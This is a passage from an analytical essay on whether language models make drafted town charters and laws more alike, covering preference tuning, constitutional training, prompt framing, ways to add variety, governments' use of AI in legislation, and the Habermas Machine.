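The last row is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two residents using the same model would get the same form of government. That chance is 38 percent for the base model and 64 percent for the tuned model, even though the three forms are equal in quality. For the tuned model to propose a town meeting as often as a council and manager, the town meeting's quality factor would have to be 15.6 times as large as the other's. Without the raters' preference for typical text, 2.5 times would be enough.

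The table treats each form of government as a single answer, but the formula applies to complete texts, and many different texts can contain the same design. Suppose 40 percent of a base model's drafts copy one stock charter with a hired manager, while the other 60 percent have an elected mayor and are split equally among six different texts. If γ is 3 and all the texts are of equal quality, the stock charter's share rises to 91 percent. The less common design comes to dominate because its drafts all use the same wording. A much-copied template like the *Model City Charter* could have this advantage.

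The size of γ for a charter is unknown. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but they used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the effect weakens as answers get longer. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ would be 1.57 for an answer of ten tokens and only about 1.006 for one of 1,000. The mechanism might then strongly affect a one-line answer about the best form of government but have little direct effect on a complete charter. It could affect reasoning systems more, because they may choose the form of government in a short plan before drafting.

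### Similar written values

Developers might also make their models' drafts more alike by training them on similar statements of values. If several companies train their models to respect human rights and be wary of concentrated power, the models could propose similar safeguards even if the rest of their training data differed.

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained with an AI constitution. The model answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, on subjects such as religion, gender roles, democracy and military rule. Pourdavood compared its answers with the averages for 90 countries. They correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th (0.77), and Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) were among the least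 similar.

Claude also gave the same answer every time to 40 of the 47 questions that it answered more than once, even at a temperature of 1. Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a citizen of a corrupt country who asks whether a military takeover is ever justified. Adding that the user was writing from Sweden, Egypt or one of ten other countries changed the tone of the advice but not its substance. If drafting works the same way, naming the country in a request for a constitution might change the preamble more than the institutions.

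On most questions, Claude's position was more extreme than any country's. This is less remarkable because the study compared one respondent with national averages. Anyone who answers 10 on a ten-point scale is more extreme than every country where some people give a lower answer. Pourdavood also chose the questions on which countries differ most, so the results do not describe Claude's values in general.

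The study cannot show that the AI constitution caused these answers, because it included no version of Claude trained without one. The training text and the raters could have pushed Claude in the same direction. Pourdavood concludes that an AI constitution may reinforce a cultural bias already in the training text. The principles in the study also come from an early list that Anthropic published in 2022, not from the much longer document of 2026.

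Researchers cannot tell from one model whether different developers' documents make their models more alike. A better test would be to train the same base model on two different AI constitutions. Pourdavood describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans and found less bias than in a model trained on the developer's own principles. Researchers could ask two such models to draft charters and compare the institutions they propose.

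### An experiment with charters

None of these studies asked a model to write governing rules. Their results come from poems, color words, survey questions and border incidents, most of which are shorter and less conventional than charters. To find out what makes charters uniform, researchers could compare drafts from several families of open models whose developers have released a version from each stage of training, as Tulu's have. At least one family should come from a Chinese developer.

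All versions need the same prompt. Because base models do not reliably follow instructions, the prompt could be the start of a document that both base and tuned models can continue, such as the title "Charter of the Town of Alder Creek" followed by the heading "Article I: Form of Government". It should not mention a mayor or a council, since that would settle part of the design. The tuned versions would also answer an ordinary request for a charter, to check whether the unusual format affects their choices.

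Each version would write 200 drafts at a temperature of 1, with no cutoff for unlikely tokens. Coders who did not know which version wrote each draft would record about 30 institutional features, such as the form of government, the size of the council and the vote needed for an amendment. They would exclude incoherent drafts, because nonsense from the base models would otherwise count as variety, and report the number excluded. Recent charters from towns of similar size in one state would serve as the human baseline.

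The three causes predict different results:

| Main cause | Drafts from base models | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training text | Already more alike than human charters | Little further change |
| Raters' preference for typical text | About as varied as human charters | Common designs become more common |
| Similar written values | About as varied as human charters | Designs that fit the values become more common, even if they were rare |

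The causes could also act together, so the researchers should estimate the size of each effect. For the raters' preference, they could estimate γ directly. In the earlier example, the base model was 2.5 times as likely to propose a council and manager as a town meeting, and the tuned model was 15.6 times as likely. Dividing the logarithm of 15.6 by the logarithm of 2.5 gives a γ of 3. If typicality is the cause, other pairs of equally good designs should give similar values. If an ombudsman appeared in 5 percent of the base model's drafts and 60 percent of the tuned model's, typicality would be an unlikely explanation, unless those drafts all followed one stock text.

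Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether changing the training text makes drafts more varied. They could continue pretraining two copies of one base model, one on charters that follow the *Model City Charter* and the other on an equally large collection of charters from many countries and periods, and then tune both in the same way. If the second model's drafts were clearly more varied, better training text would help. If both models still proposed a council of seven and a hired manager, the developer would have to change the tuning. Pretraining two models from scratch would be a cleaner comparison, but few organizations could afford it for models as large as the leading ones.

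## Prompt wording, assigned roles and language as causes

The proposed experiment with charters would give every model the same request, so that differences between the drafts came from training. Researchers can also give one model many different requests. If its drafts vary a lot, some of their usual sameness comes from people asking for the same thing in the same way. Residents of a town could reduce that part of the sameness by changing how they ask, without needing a developer to change the model's training.

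### A republican default

*Constitutional Drift*, a preprint, examined how two leading models explain Westminster democracy, the parliamentary system that Britain passed on to Canada, Australia and many other former colonies. It used three kinds of request. Naturalistic requests were ordinary questions that left terms such as "democracy", "legitimacy" and "authority" undefined. Knowledge controls tested whether the models knew how Westminster institutions work. Constrained requests prohibited republican framings.

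The models answered the naturalistic requests in republican terms, often with American vocabulary. In their answers, sovereignty belonged to the people, a document listed their rights, and officials drew their authority from elections. The models treated the British tradition of residual liberty, in which people are free to do whatever the law does not forbid, as a shortcoming. They also evaluated a president's veto differently from a governor's power to withhold assent from a bill, although the two have the same function. Yet they explained the Westminster rules accurately once the request ruled out the republican framings.

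A lack of knowledge therefore does not explain the model's default framing. This default disadvantages users who are not experts, because users have to know which framings to prohibit to get an accurate explanation of the system.

The preprint tested explanations, so applying its result to drafts is an inference. If drafting works the same way, a New Zealander who asks for "a democratic constitution" would get a long list of protected rights and perhaps a president, while one who asks for a constitution "in which parliament is supreme" would get something closer to New Zealand's own system. But a request that prohibits the republican framings also supplies part of the answer, so the result doesn't show how much a more ordinary change of wording would shift the default. The preprint also didn't put the questions to people, many of whom might describe democracy in republican terms too.

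### The same dilemmas in nine languages

Much of the English-language text about democracy is American, so prompting in another language might produce different institutions. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a related idea with moral dilemmas. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated the acceptability of acts such as evading taxes or making an informal payment to an official for a permit. They did this in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. Explicit versions of a dilemma stated that the institutions involved had failed, and ambiguous versions left this open. Control dilemmas concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

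Three models then sorted a sample of the answers into five styles of reasoning, ranging from liberal philosophical reasoning to reasoning that examines how well the institutions work. The liberal style made up 74 percent of the coded answers about institutions. That figure is probably too high, because Powdthavee used the code nearer the liberal end whenever the three models disagreed. They disagreed often, with a kappa of 0.49, well below the minimum of 0.70 he had set in advance, so the results on style are exploratory.

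To measure how much the style depended on the language, Powdthavee used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (every language has the same mix of styles) to 1 (the language and the style correspond as closely as they can). The formula is

V = √(χ² / (*n*(*k* − 1))),

where *n* is the number of answers and *k* is the number of languages or the number of styles, whichever is smaller. To get χ², one takes each count's difference from the count expected if all languages had the same mix, squares it, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

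Suppose 80 of 100 Danish answers and 70 of 100 Hindi ones use the liberal style. The expected counts for each language are 75 liberal answers and 25 in other styles, so every observed count differs from its expected count by 5. Then χ² is 25/75 + 25/75 + 25/25 + 25/25, or 2.67, and V is √(2.67/200), or 0.115. If the gap between the languages were five points instead of ten, with the same average, V would be half as large.

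In the study, V was 0.105 for the ambiguous dilemmas and 0.059 for the explicit ones. Both are small, roughly the size of the ten-point and five-point gaps in the example. Part of the difference comes from the formula, because the ambiguous answers fell into only four of the five styles, which makes *k* smaller and V larger. With the same *k*, the explicit figure would be 0.068.

The acceptability ratings show a similar but weaker pattern. Ratings varied more across languages for the ambiguous dilemmas than for the control ones (p = 0.007), but not significantly more than for the explicit ones (p = 0.086). In an earlier round of 48,128 ratings, where every dilemma about institutions was explicit, language accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation.

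Powdthavee's explanation is that naming a corrupt official or a broken tax system triggers a uniform response the models learned in tuning, while vaguer wording lets associations from each language affect the ratings. If so, ratings should differ most between languages whose countries have the most different institutions. Across all nine languages, that relationship was weak (correlation 0.158, p = 0.206). The correlation rose to 0.517 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the data.

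A request for a charter necessarily names institutions, so the explicit dilemmas are the closer comparison. They suggest that translating the request would change little. However, GPT-4o translated the dilemmas from English. A Bengali speaker who wrote her own request, using local names for local offices, would change its content as well as its language.

### One legal question, four framings

Instructions about method had a much larger effect in a small simulation that Coan and Surden describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to act as a US Supreme Court justice and decide two real cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions, under the law as it stood before the Court ruled on either.

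Each model decided each case four times, each time under a different instruction. One instruction specified no method. Another specified the liberal approach of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, under which the Constitution's meaning develops over time. The other two specified originalism, under which the text keeps the meaning it had for the public when it was adopted. The longer originalist instruction added that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then rely on precedent and moral reasoning, among other things.

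| Instruction | Abortion | University admissions |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Keep precedent | Keep precedent |
| Liberal approach | Keep precedent | Keep precedent |
| Originalism, short description | Overrule | Overrule |
| Originalism, long description | Keep precedent | Reported inconsistently |

The last entry is unclear because the article's results table conflicts with its discussion. Both show that GPT-4 and Claude gave matching answers to all eight prompts, so all the variation in the results came from the instructions and the cases.

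The models also reversed themselves in all eight cases when Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments. The simulation was only an illustration and used models from 2024, but Gubelmann and Hongler also found sensitivity to framing in *Too Fast, Too Shallow*. They tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on three constitutional questions and found that logically irrelevant aspects of the reasoning heavily influenced the models.

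If charters work like these cases, a model's default design is easy to change, but the same instruction will move different models to the same new design. Variety among the five residents' drafts would then depend on whether their prompts differ. If all five copy a popular prompt that begins "You are an expert in local government", their drafts may differ from the default but still match each other.

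Coan and Surden warn that mentioning originalism in a prompt, even to say it is "not the only one" of the available methods, might push a model toward it. A resident who writes "not necessarily a council and manager" runs the same risk. Coan and Surden recommend asking a question in several ways, requesting competing perspectives, and having the model list its assumptions.

A request can also specify the subject but leave an important choice to the model. In 2025 Green asked ChatGPT for a Louisiana constitution that protected both religious liberty and religious pluralism. She noticed that the result favored the Establishment Clause, the US rule against an official religion, when the Supreme Court seemed to favor the Free Exercise Clause, which protects religious practice.

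### Constitutions in someone else's voice

The political scientist Beau Breslin and his student Prairie Gunnels had ChatGPT write a constitution for each of seven American generations, from the Greatest Generation (born from 1901 on) to Generation Alpha (today's children). They compared the drafts in a series of essays for The Fulcrum, an online publication about democracy.

The bills of rights described in The Fulcrum's *Part IV* differ a good deal across generations. The drafts for the two oldest generations list traditional freedoms, such as speech, religion and the rights of the accused. Environmental rights first appear in the Baby Boomers' draft, and the Millennials' draft requires the government to act against climate change. The Generation Z draft makes internet access a human right.

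Some of these differences are in rhetoric and others are in rules. The US Constitution protects speech by forbidding Congress to restrict it, while the Alpha draft gives every individual "the right to speak, think, and express themselves freely". A court could read both as giving the same protection. But the Alpha draft also promises every citizen healthcare, education and clean water, which would give the government duties that the US Constitution does not impose.

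The roles also produced a few new bodies. According to the essay on ratification in The Fulcrum, the Generation Z draft calls for a Youth Council of 16- to 25-year-olds to check that a proposed constitution meets the next generation's priorities. The Alpha draft calls for a permanent Intergenerational Council with a similar purpose. Both councils are institutional features, but monitoring is a modest power compared with passing laws or removing a president.

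All seven drafts protect the right to bear arms, which very few countries' constitutions do, though the later drafts add background checks, licensing guidelines and other restrictions. Breslin and Gunnels take the right's presence in every draft as a sign of how important it remains to Americans. Its presence could equally be ChatGPT's default for any American constitution, since the same model wrote all seven. Skidmore College's *Multigenerational lessons on the Constitution from a Skidmore professor and student* also reports that liberty, justice and general welfare remain constant across the generations, and that each generation wants a more democratic amendment process.

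A draft with no assigned generation would help to separate these explanations. Several drafts per generation would also help, because with only one, some of the differences could be chance. Coding the drafts for features such as the number of chambers and the method of choosing a president would show whether the roles changed the structure of government or mainly the list of rights.

The same method works for individual politicians. Times Union's *The Trump Constitution* (2025), a newspaper commentary, describes using ChatGPT to write a constitution that reflects Donald Trump's beliefs and priorities, and suggests doing the same for Chuck Schumer, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Clarence Thomas. The Trump version bore little resemblance to the 1787 text. A role can therefore move a draft far from the US Constitution, though a draft with no role might also differ from the 1787 text, if only because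 it would use modern language and include modern rights.

Assigning a role may also lead a model to express the popular image of a position instead of the position itself. Coan and Surden note that most scholars think affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet both models ruled against it when told to act as originalists. They suggest the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. A "Generation Z constitution" might likewise reflect what people write about Generation Z more than what its members want. Sometimes the role has little effect, as when the authoritarian characters in Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies voted for every provision.

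### The same second answer

Models told to avoid the obvious answer moved to the same second answer, according to *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026). It describes 127,918 answers to everyday questions that Cody Collier collected from 65 models made by 30 companies. The obvious answers included *Man's Search for Meaning*, which the models named 73 percent of the time when asked which book would change the user's life, and computer science, which they chose in 90 percent of answers when asked what to study.

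Adding specific details about the user's situation did shift the results, as did adding a random number to choose with. Neely cautions that the experiment is one person's work, although an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

None of these questions involved governing rules, so the following example is invented. Five residents each ask a model to "Write a charter for the town of Alder Creek", and every draft has a council and a hired manager. If all five add "Avoid the obvious form of government", every draft may have an elected mayor instead. The drafts are then less conventional, but they still don't differ on this feature. The instruction would add variety only if some residents used it and others did not.

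### Several drafts with probabilities

A resident can instead ask for several designs: "List five forms of government for Alder Creek, with the probability that you would propose each." Preference tuning favors the most common design when a model chooses only one. A list lets the model include others, as when Claude gave realistic probabilities for US states in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The resident then rolls two ten-sided dice to get a number from 1 to 100 and asks for a full charter with the matching design.

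| Form of government | Stated probability | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Council and hired manager | 0.55 | 1–55 |
| Elected mayor and council | 0.25 | 56–80 |
| Town meeting | 0.12 | 81–92 |
| Commissioners who each run a department | 0.05 | 93–97 |
| Council chosen by lot | 0.03 | 98–100 |

A roll of 84 gives a town meeting. If two residents each roll using the same list, they get the same form of government 38 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the original request. Giving all five forms an equal chance would lower the 38 percent to 20, but a council chosen by lot would then come up as often as a council and manager, whether or not it suited the town.

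The dice matter because a model is a poor source of random numbers. *The Knight and the Seven of Hearts* (Shahade, 2026) reports that models asked to pick a number from one to ten choose seven every time. Seven is also people's favorite. A model that made its own "random" choice from the list could therefore give every resident the same one.

This method varies only what the resident asks the model to list, so the full charters could still share a two-thirds amendment rule and a preamble about dignity. Varying every feature this way would be laborious and could produce combinations that don't work, such as a town meeting with a council quorum.

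### Mixing models

Residents could also use different models. How much this helps depends on how far the models' defaults differ. Suppose one model proposes a hired manager in 90 percent of its drafts and an elected mayor in the rest. Two residents who use it will get the same form of government 82 percent of the time. If each resident picks at random between that model and another that proposes a manager 80 percent of the time, the figure falls only to 74.5 percent. If the second model instead proposes a manager 30 percent of the time, the figure falls to 52 percent.

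Country of origin is an uncertain guide to which models to combine. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) asked 12 models for their top three answers to questions such as the best castles in Ireland, and scored each model by its agreement with the consensus of the other 11, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The five Chinese models averaged 0.47 and the six American ones 0.38. DeepSeek agreed with the others most, at 0.59, and Claude Haiku least, at 0.32. An American user who added DeepSeek for an outside view might therefore get the consensus again. The prompt asked every model for its "own independent opinion", but this evidently did not remove the agreement.

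Different models can also share omissions. In an experiment reported by AlgorithmWatch, models listed 100 historical events. Two lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events on average, and a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14. Switching models thus made the lists slightly more varied, but the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times across the sample and the fall of Angkor never appeared. Similarly, a dozen models could propose various mixtures of mayors, managers and councils without any proposing a town meeting.

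The residents would also have to keep the differences they find. If they ask several models for charters and adopt whatever most of the drafts contain, they will end up with the shared default, and the agreement among the drafts will make it seem independently supported.

### Local facts

Information about Alder Creek could make the charters both more varied and better suited to the town, while dice and extra models only add variety. In an example from outside politics, TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 in five new chats for a text message canceling dinner with a friend. Two of the replies matched word for word, and none gave a reason or suggested a day to reschedule. Adding a few details brought the message closer to one he would send.

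For the charter, the resident might write: "Alder Creek has 900 people. Most working adults are at sea from May to September. Two council seats had no candidate at the last election, and the town can't afford a full-time manager." These facts make the usual design hard to run. A suitable draft might provide for a council of three, main votes in winter, and a manager shared with the next town.

The town's name and region alone would probably help much less. When Pourdavood told Claude which country a user was writing from, the tone of its advice changed but the substance did not. The useful facts are those that rule out a design or make another more practical.

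Local facts in the prompt would make charters differ more between towns than within one. Five residents of Alder Creek who supply the same information may still get similar charters, which is fine if the design suits the town. To check that the facts affected more than the preamble, a resident could send the same request with the details of an inland farming town of 30,000 and compare the institutional features. If the second draft replaces the fishing boats with wheat fields but keeps the council of three and the winter votes, the model has changed only the description of the town.

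## Models in constitution drafting, law-making and public deliberation

A town that chooses its form of government at random may get a less suitable charter than the one a model would have proposed first. Choosing at random makes sense only if towns lose something by all having the same rules.

### When sameness does harm

One danger of shared rules is that a single flaw can affect every institution that adopts them. Suppose 100 towns adopt the same charter, which has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, such as a deadlock that nobody foresaw. On average, five towns will have a flawed charter, just as they would if each had written its own with the same risk. But the shared charter has a 5 percent chance of failing in all 100 towns, whereas the chance that 20 or more of 100 independent charters fail is less than one in a million.

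This matters when simultaneous failures do more harm than scattered ones. A state can send administrators to five deadlocked towns more easily than to 100. It also matters when people look for loopholes. *Reimagining Democracy*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes how a few people subvert complex systems at the expense of the many, and predicts that AI will make such tricks easier to find. Once someone finds a trick that works in one town, it will work in every town with the same charter. If the flaw is minor, though, sameness can help, because the first town to discover it can warn the other 99 and they can all adopt the same amendment.

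Sameness can also do harm without causing a disaster. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that shared algorithmic advice can benefit each person who relies on it but leave society worse off. Thejaswi and colleagues find a similar problem in a mathematical model of writing style. Each writer gains clarity by conforming to a shared language model's style but ignores the value that a distinctive style has for other people, so writers may conform more than is best for the group.

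Charters could have the same problem, because experiments mostly benefit the towns that don't run them. Suppose an untried charter has a 10 percent chance of working better than the standard one. No town has much reason to try it alone. But if ten towns each tried a different untried charter, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one worked better, and every other town could then copy it. If all ten tried the same one, the chance would still be 10 percent. Schneier makes the related point that incremental reform can leave a society stuck at a "local maximum", a system that no small change would improve even though a very different one would be better.

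This argument assumes that towns can tell which charters work and can change their own. A town that does well under an unusual charter may owe its success to something else, such as a new factory. In the meantime, about nine of the ten experimenting towns are governed by a charter no better than the standard one.

A design that fits local conditions poorly would be a problem even if only one town used it. People who copy foreign constitutions also run this risk, but models have particular difficulty with places whose laws are hard to find. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, explains in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that Caribbean laws are often not available online in one place. A model then has to rely on news stories and opinion articles to work out what the law is. For the UK, whose laws are online, she expects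 a model to give drafters a fairly accurate starting point. Governments whose laws are hardest to find online may also be the most tempted to use models, since the Gleaner reports a chronic shortage of legislative drafters. A drafter can reduce the problem by including the relevant local laws in the request.

### When sameness helps

Shared rules are easier to check and interpret. If 50 towns define a quorum in the same words, a court ruling about one town's charter helps the other 49 understand theirs. Thejaswi and colleagues accept that shared conventions can improve clarity and reduce errors, so they ask when convergence becomes excessive.

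This is a better argument for common wording than for common institutions. Two towns can define a quorum in identical words but require four members to attend in one and nine in the other, and both would still benefit from the court's ruling.

Convergence may also reflect learning. If towns tried several forms of government and most switched to a council and manager because it worked better, their charters would have grown alike for a good reason. But the charters would be equally similar if the towns had just followed a fashion. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether towns that switched did better than similar towns that didn't, and whether towns with bad results switched back.

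Variety is therefore most valuable for institutional choices whose effects are uncertain but observable, and least valuable for definitions and other routine provisions. If charters converged mainly on routine provisions, as the programs in Burtch's study converged on routine code, most of that similarity would be useful.

### What happens when people write with models

How much variety survives depends on how far people follow the model. Thejaswi and colleagues represent an author's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often the author writes "shall" instead of "must". If *r* is the author's preferred style, *q* the model's style and λ the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1, the author's style settles at

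(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*.

Suppose one drafter uses "shall" 90 percent of the time, another uses it 10 percent of the time, and the model uses it 50 percent of the time. If λ is 0.6, each drafter moves 60 percent of the way toward the model's rate. They end up at 66 and 34 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 32. Retraining the model on the drafters' texts changes the style they move toward, but it doesn't change the gap if everyone conforms equally. Personalized models, which learn partly from their own user's writing, can preserve more variety. These results describe an idealized population, and the value of λ for real drafters is unknown.

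Abdulhai and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and 45 wrote without a language model. About half of the 55 used the model heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than in the group without access. The heavy users' essays also clustered tightly in an embedding map. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the group without access.

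The researchers randomized access to the model, but not how heavily people used it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, which could explain some of the neutral essays. The 28 light users, 12 of whom refused to let the model write any of their essay, wrote essays similar to those of people without access.

A charter can't stay neutral between an elected mayor and a hired manager. If models also tend toward neutrality when they help write rules, their drafts might be vague instead, like Ricaud and Galushko's drafts, which often required "due process" without saying who would provide it.

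Earlier experiments also found that people's texts converge when they write with models. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarizes three of these experiments. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made stories individually better but more alike. Padmakumar and He found less variety among essays by different people when they wrote with an instruction-tuned model. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model converged as a group, although each felt more productive.

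Polishing a finished text with a model seems to affect style more than content. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts from before ChatGPT's release, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts. Across data sets and models, rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent. Because variance is in squared units, the typical distance from the average fell by less, 11 to 29 percent. The rewrites mostly preserved meaning, with 87 percent of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites above 0.95.

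The same team tracked real writing from 2018 onward. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of writing complexity fell in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news, although the abstracts had already been growing more uniform. Changes in the amount of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The researchers suggest that professional editing and house standards may limit the effect in news. Legislative drafting offices also have strict house styles, so AI may have less stylistic variety to remove from statutes.

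A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a text still means the same thing. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the claims in essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. In a legal rule, an edit as small as replacing "may" with "shall" can change the meaning.

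Using models can also change how experts evaluate texts. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews scored papers about one point higher on average, and gave less weight to the clarity and significance of the research and more to reproducibility and scalability. If town councils used models to evaluate proposed charters, the councils' criteria could also shift in a common direction.

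### Editors and first drafters

When a model edits a charter, people have already chosen the institutions it describes. The main risks are a more uniform style and small, unnoticed changes of meaning, such as "advice" becoming "consent". A town clerk can catch these by comparing the edited charter with the original line by line.

When a language model writes the first draft of a town charter, it chooses every institution that the request leaves open. If the draft includes a town manager, the clerk has no earlier version to compare it with, and nothing in the draft shows that the model could have proposed a town meeting instead. Residents may then spend months debating the manager's powers without asking whether they want a manager. The town could avoid this by making its main choices before anyone requests a draft.

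Using a model to check drafts carries some of both risks. If every town asks a model what its charter is missing, and the model always recommends an ethics board, even charters drafted entirely by people will all gain one.

### Official use

ChatGPT wrote the first draft of an ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil. According to The Independent, councilman Ramiro Rosário asked it for a proposal to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. All 36 council members approved the text in October 2023, as SCMP reports, and Rosário's 35 colleagues did not know that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance took effect on November 23, and Rosário revealed its origin six days later. His request was only 289 characters long. The council approved some choices that no person had made, because the bill included ChatGPT's own suggestions, as Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality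 has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports.

Some American lawmakers have also disclosed using models. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that New York Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and US Representative Ro Khanna used AI in drafting legislation in 2023, and that Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes.

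The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a system that would use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, and regularly suggest changes to the law. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* announced that the system would speed up law-making by up to 70 percent. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) describes the plan as part of a wider trend, noting that France has trained its own model for legislative work and that Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative law in 2020.

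The Emirati system was still in development in November 2026. According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the government hopes to open it to federal and local bodies next year, and specialists will review its drafts. A January government white paper, summarized in UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), describes AI as an assistant to legislators, not a replacement. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that a December decree-law prohibited AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities.

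The plan could make countries' laws more alike even if people review every draft. The Dubai Media Office describes a system that will follow "the best international policies and legislative practices" and adapt them to the country's circumstances. If several governments built such systems and followed the same few countries, their laws would converge. How much would depend on how seriously each government took adapting what it borrowed to its own circumstances.

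Official drafters in several Commonwealth countries are more cautious. In May 2026, a UK minister answering a parliamentary question for the Cabinet Office (2026) said that officials most commonly use AI to check and critique draft legislation, and that a human lead drafter remains responsible for the text. A month earlier, HM Treasury (2026) had replied that it does not use AI to draft legislation. The *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, Australia's federal drafting office, lists tasks such as summarizing internal documents and writing routine messages, but not drafting bills.

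New Zealand's drafting office tested whether a model could write first drafts of explanatory notes, which explain a bill clause by clause. Apolitical reports that the office limited the test to bills that amend existing laws. Jersey's drafters helped set up an AI working group for the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, according to a report to the island's States Assembly (2026). Shared guidance from such a group could make drafting more uniform whether or not drafters use AI.

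Other legislatures use AI mainly to manage documents. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and that Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a tool that checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. If staff in many legislatures consult the same models, those models could influence even laws that legislatures wouldn't describe as AI-written.

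California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026 to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in law-making. Lawmakers could still use AI for research and drafting help. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both houses and then the voters' approval. It would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human judgment, but Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that. Law professor Ryan Calo questions how lawmakers could tell assistance from replacement.

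The amendment would do little about homogenization. Forty legislators could ask a model for the same kind of bill, read the drafts carefully and use their own judgment in adopting them, and the 40 bills could still be nearly identical. Legislators also had other sources of ready-made text long before AI, and NPR notes that they often adopt lobbyists' bills with few changes. A model that replaced one lobbyist's template could even increase variety.

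None of these official accounts measures whether enacted laws have become more alike, and the data that Sourati and colleagues tracked over time came from stories, abstracts and news. To find out, researchers could compare bills from legislatures that adopted AI tools early with bills from similar legislatures that did not, before and after the tools arrived. They would have to separately identify text copied from lobbyists or other states. They should compare institutional features as well as wording.

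### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Models can also help people agree on what a law or charter should contain. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through free discussion. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes the participants' side of the procedure, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains how the system selects a statement:

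1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether childcare should be free for everyone.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes several candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting formula combines the predicted rankings to select a statement.
5. Participants rank the statements they see and write critiques.
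6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements.
7. Participants rank the revised statements and choose a winner.

The voting formula can decide the result. Suppose five residents of Alder Creek discuss their form of government, and the system predicts these rankings for three statements:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Elected mayor | Council chooses mayor | Town meeting |
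| 2 | Council chooses mayor | Town meeting | Elected mayor |

If only first choices count, the statement favoring an elected mayor wins three to two. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the statement favoring a mayor chosen by the council wins seven to six. However well the model writes, the first formula follows the majority, while the second favors a statement that nobody ranks last.

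The trials involved 5,734 people in the UK. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that participants preferred the system's statements to those by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56 percent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before it. Language models have become far more capable since these results were published in 2024.

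The Habermas Machine is closer to an editor than a first drafter, because the opinions come from the participants. But it does nothing to widen their options. *Democratic AI is Possible* notes that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If none of the five residents has heard of choosing a council by lot, the procedure gives them no particular reason to consider it.

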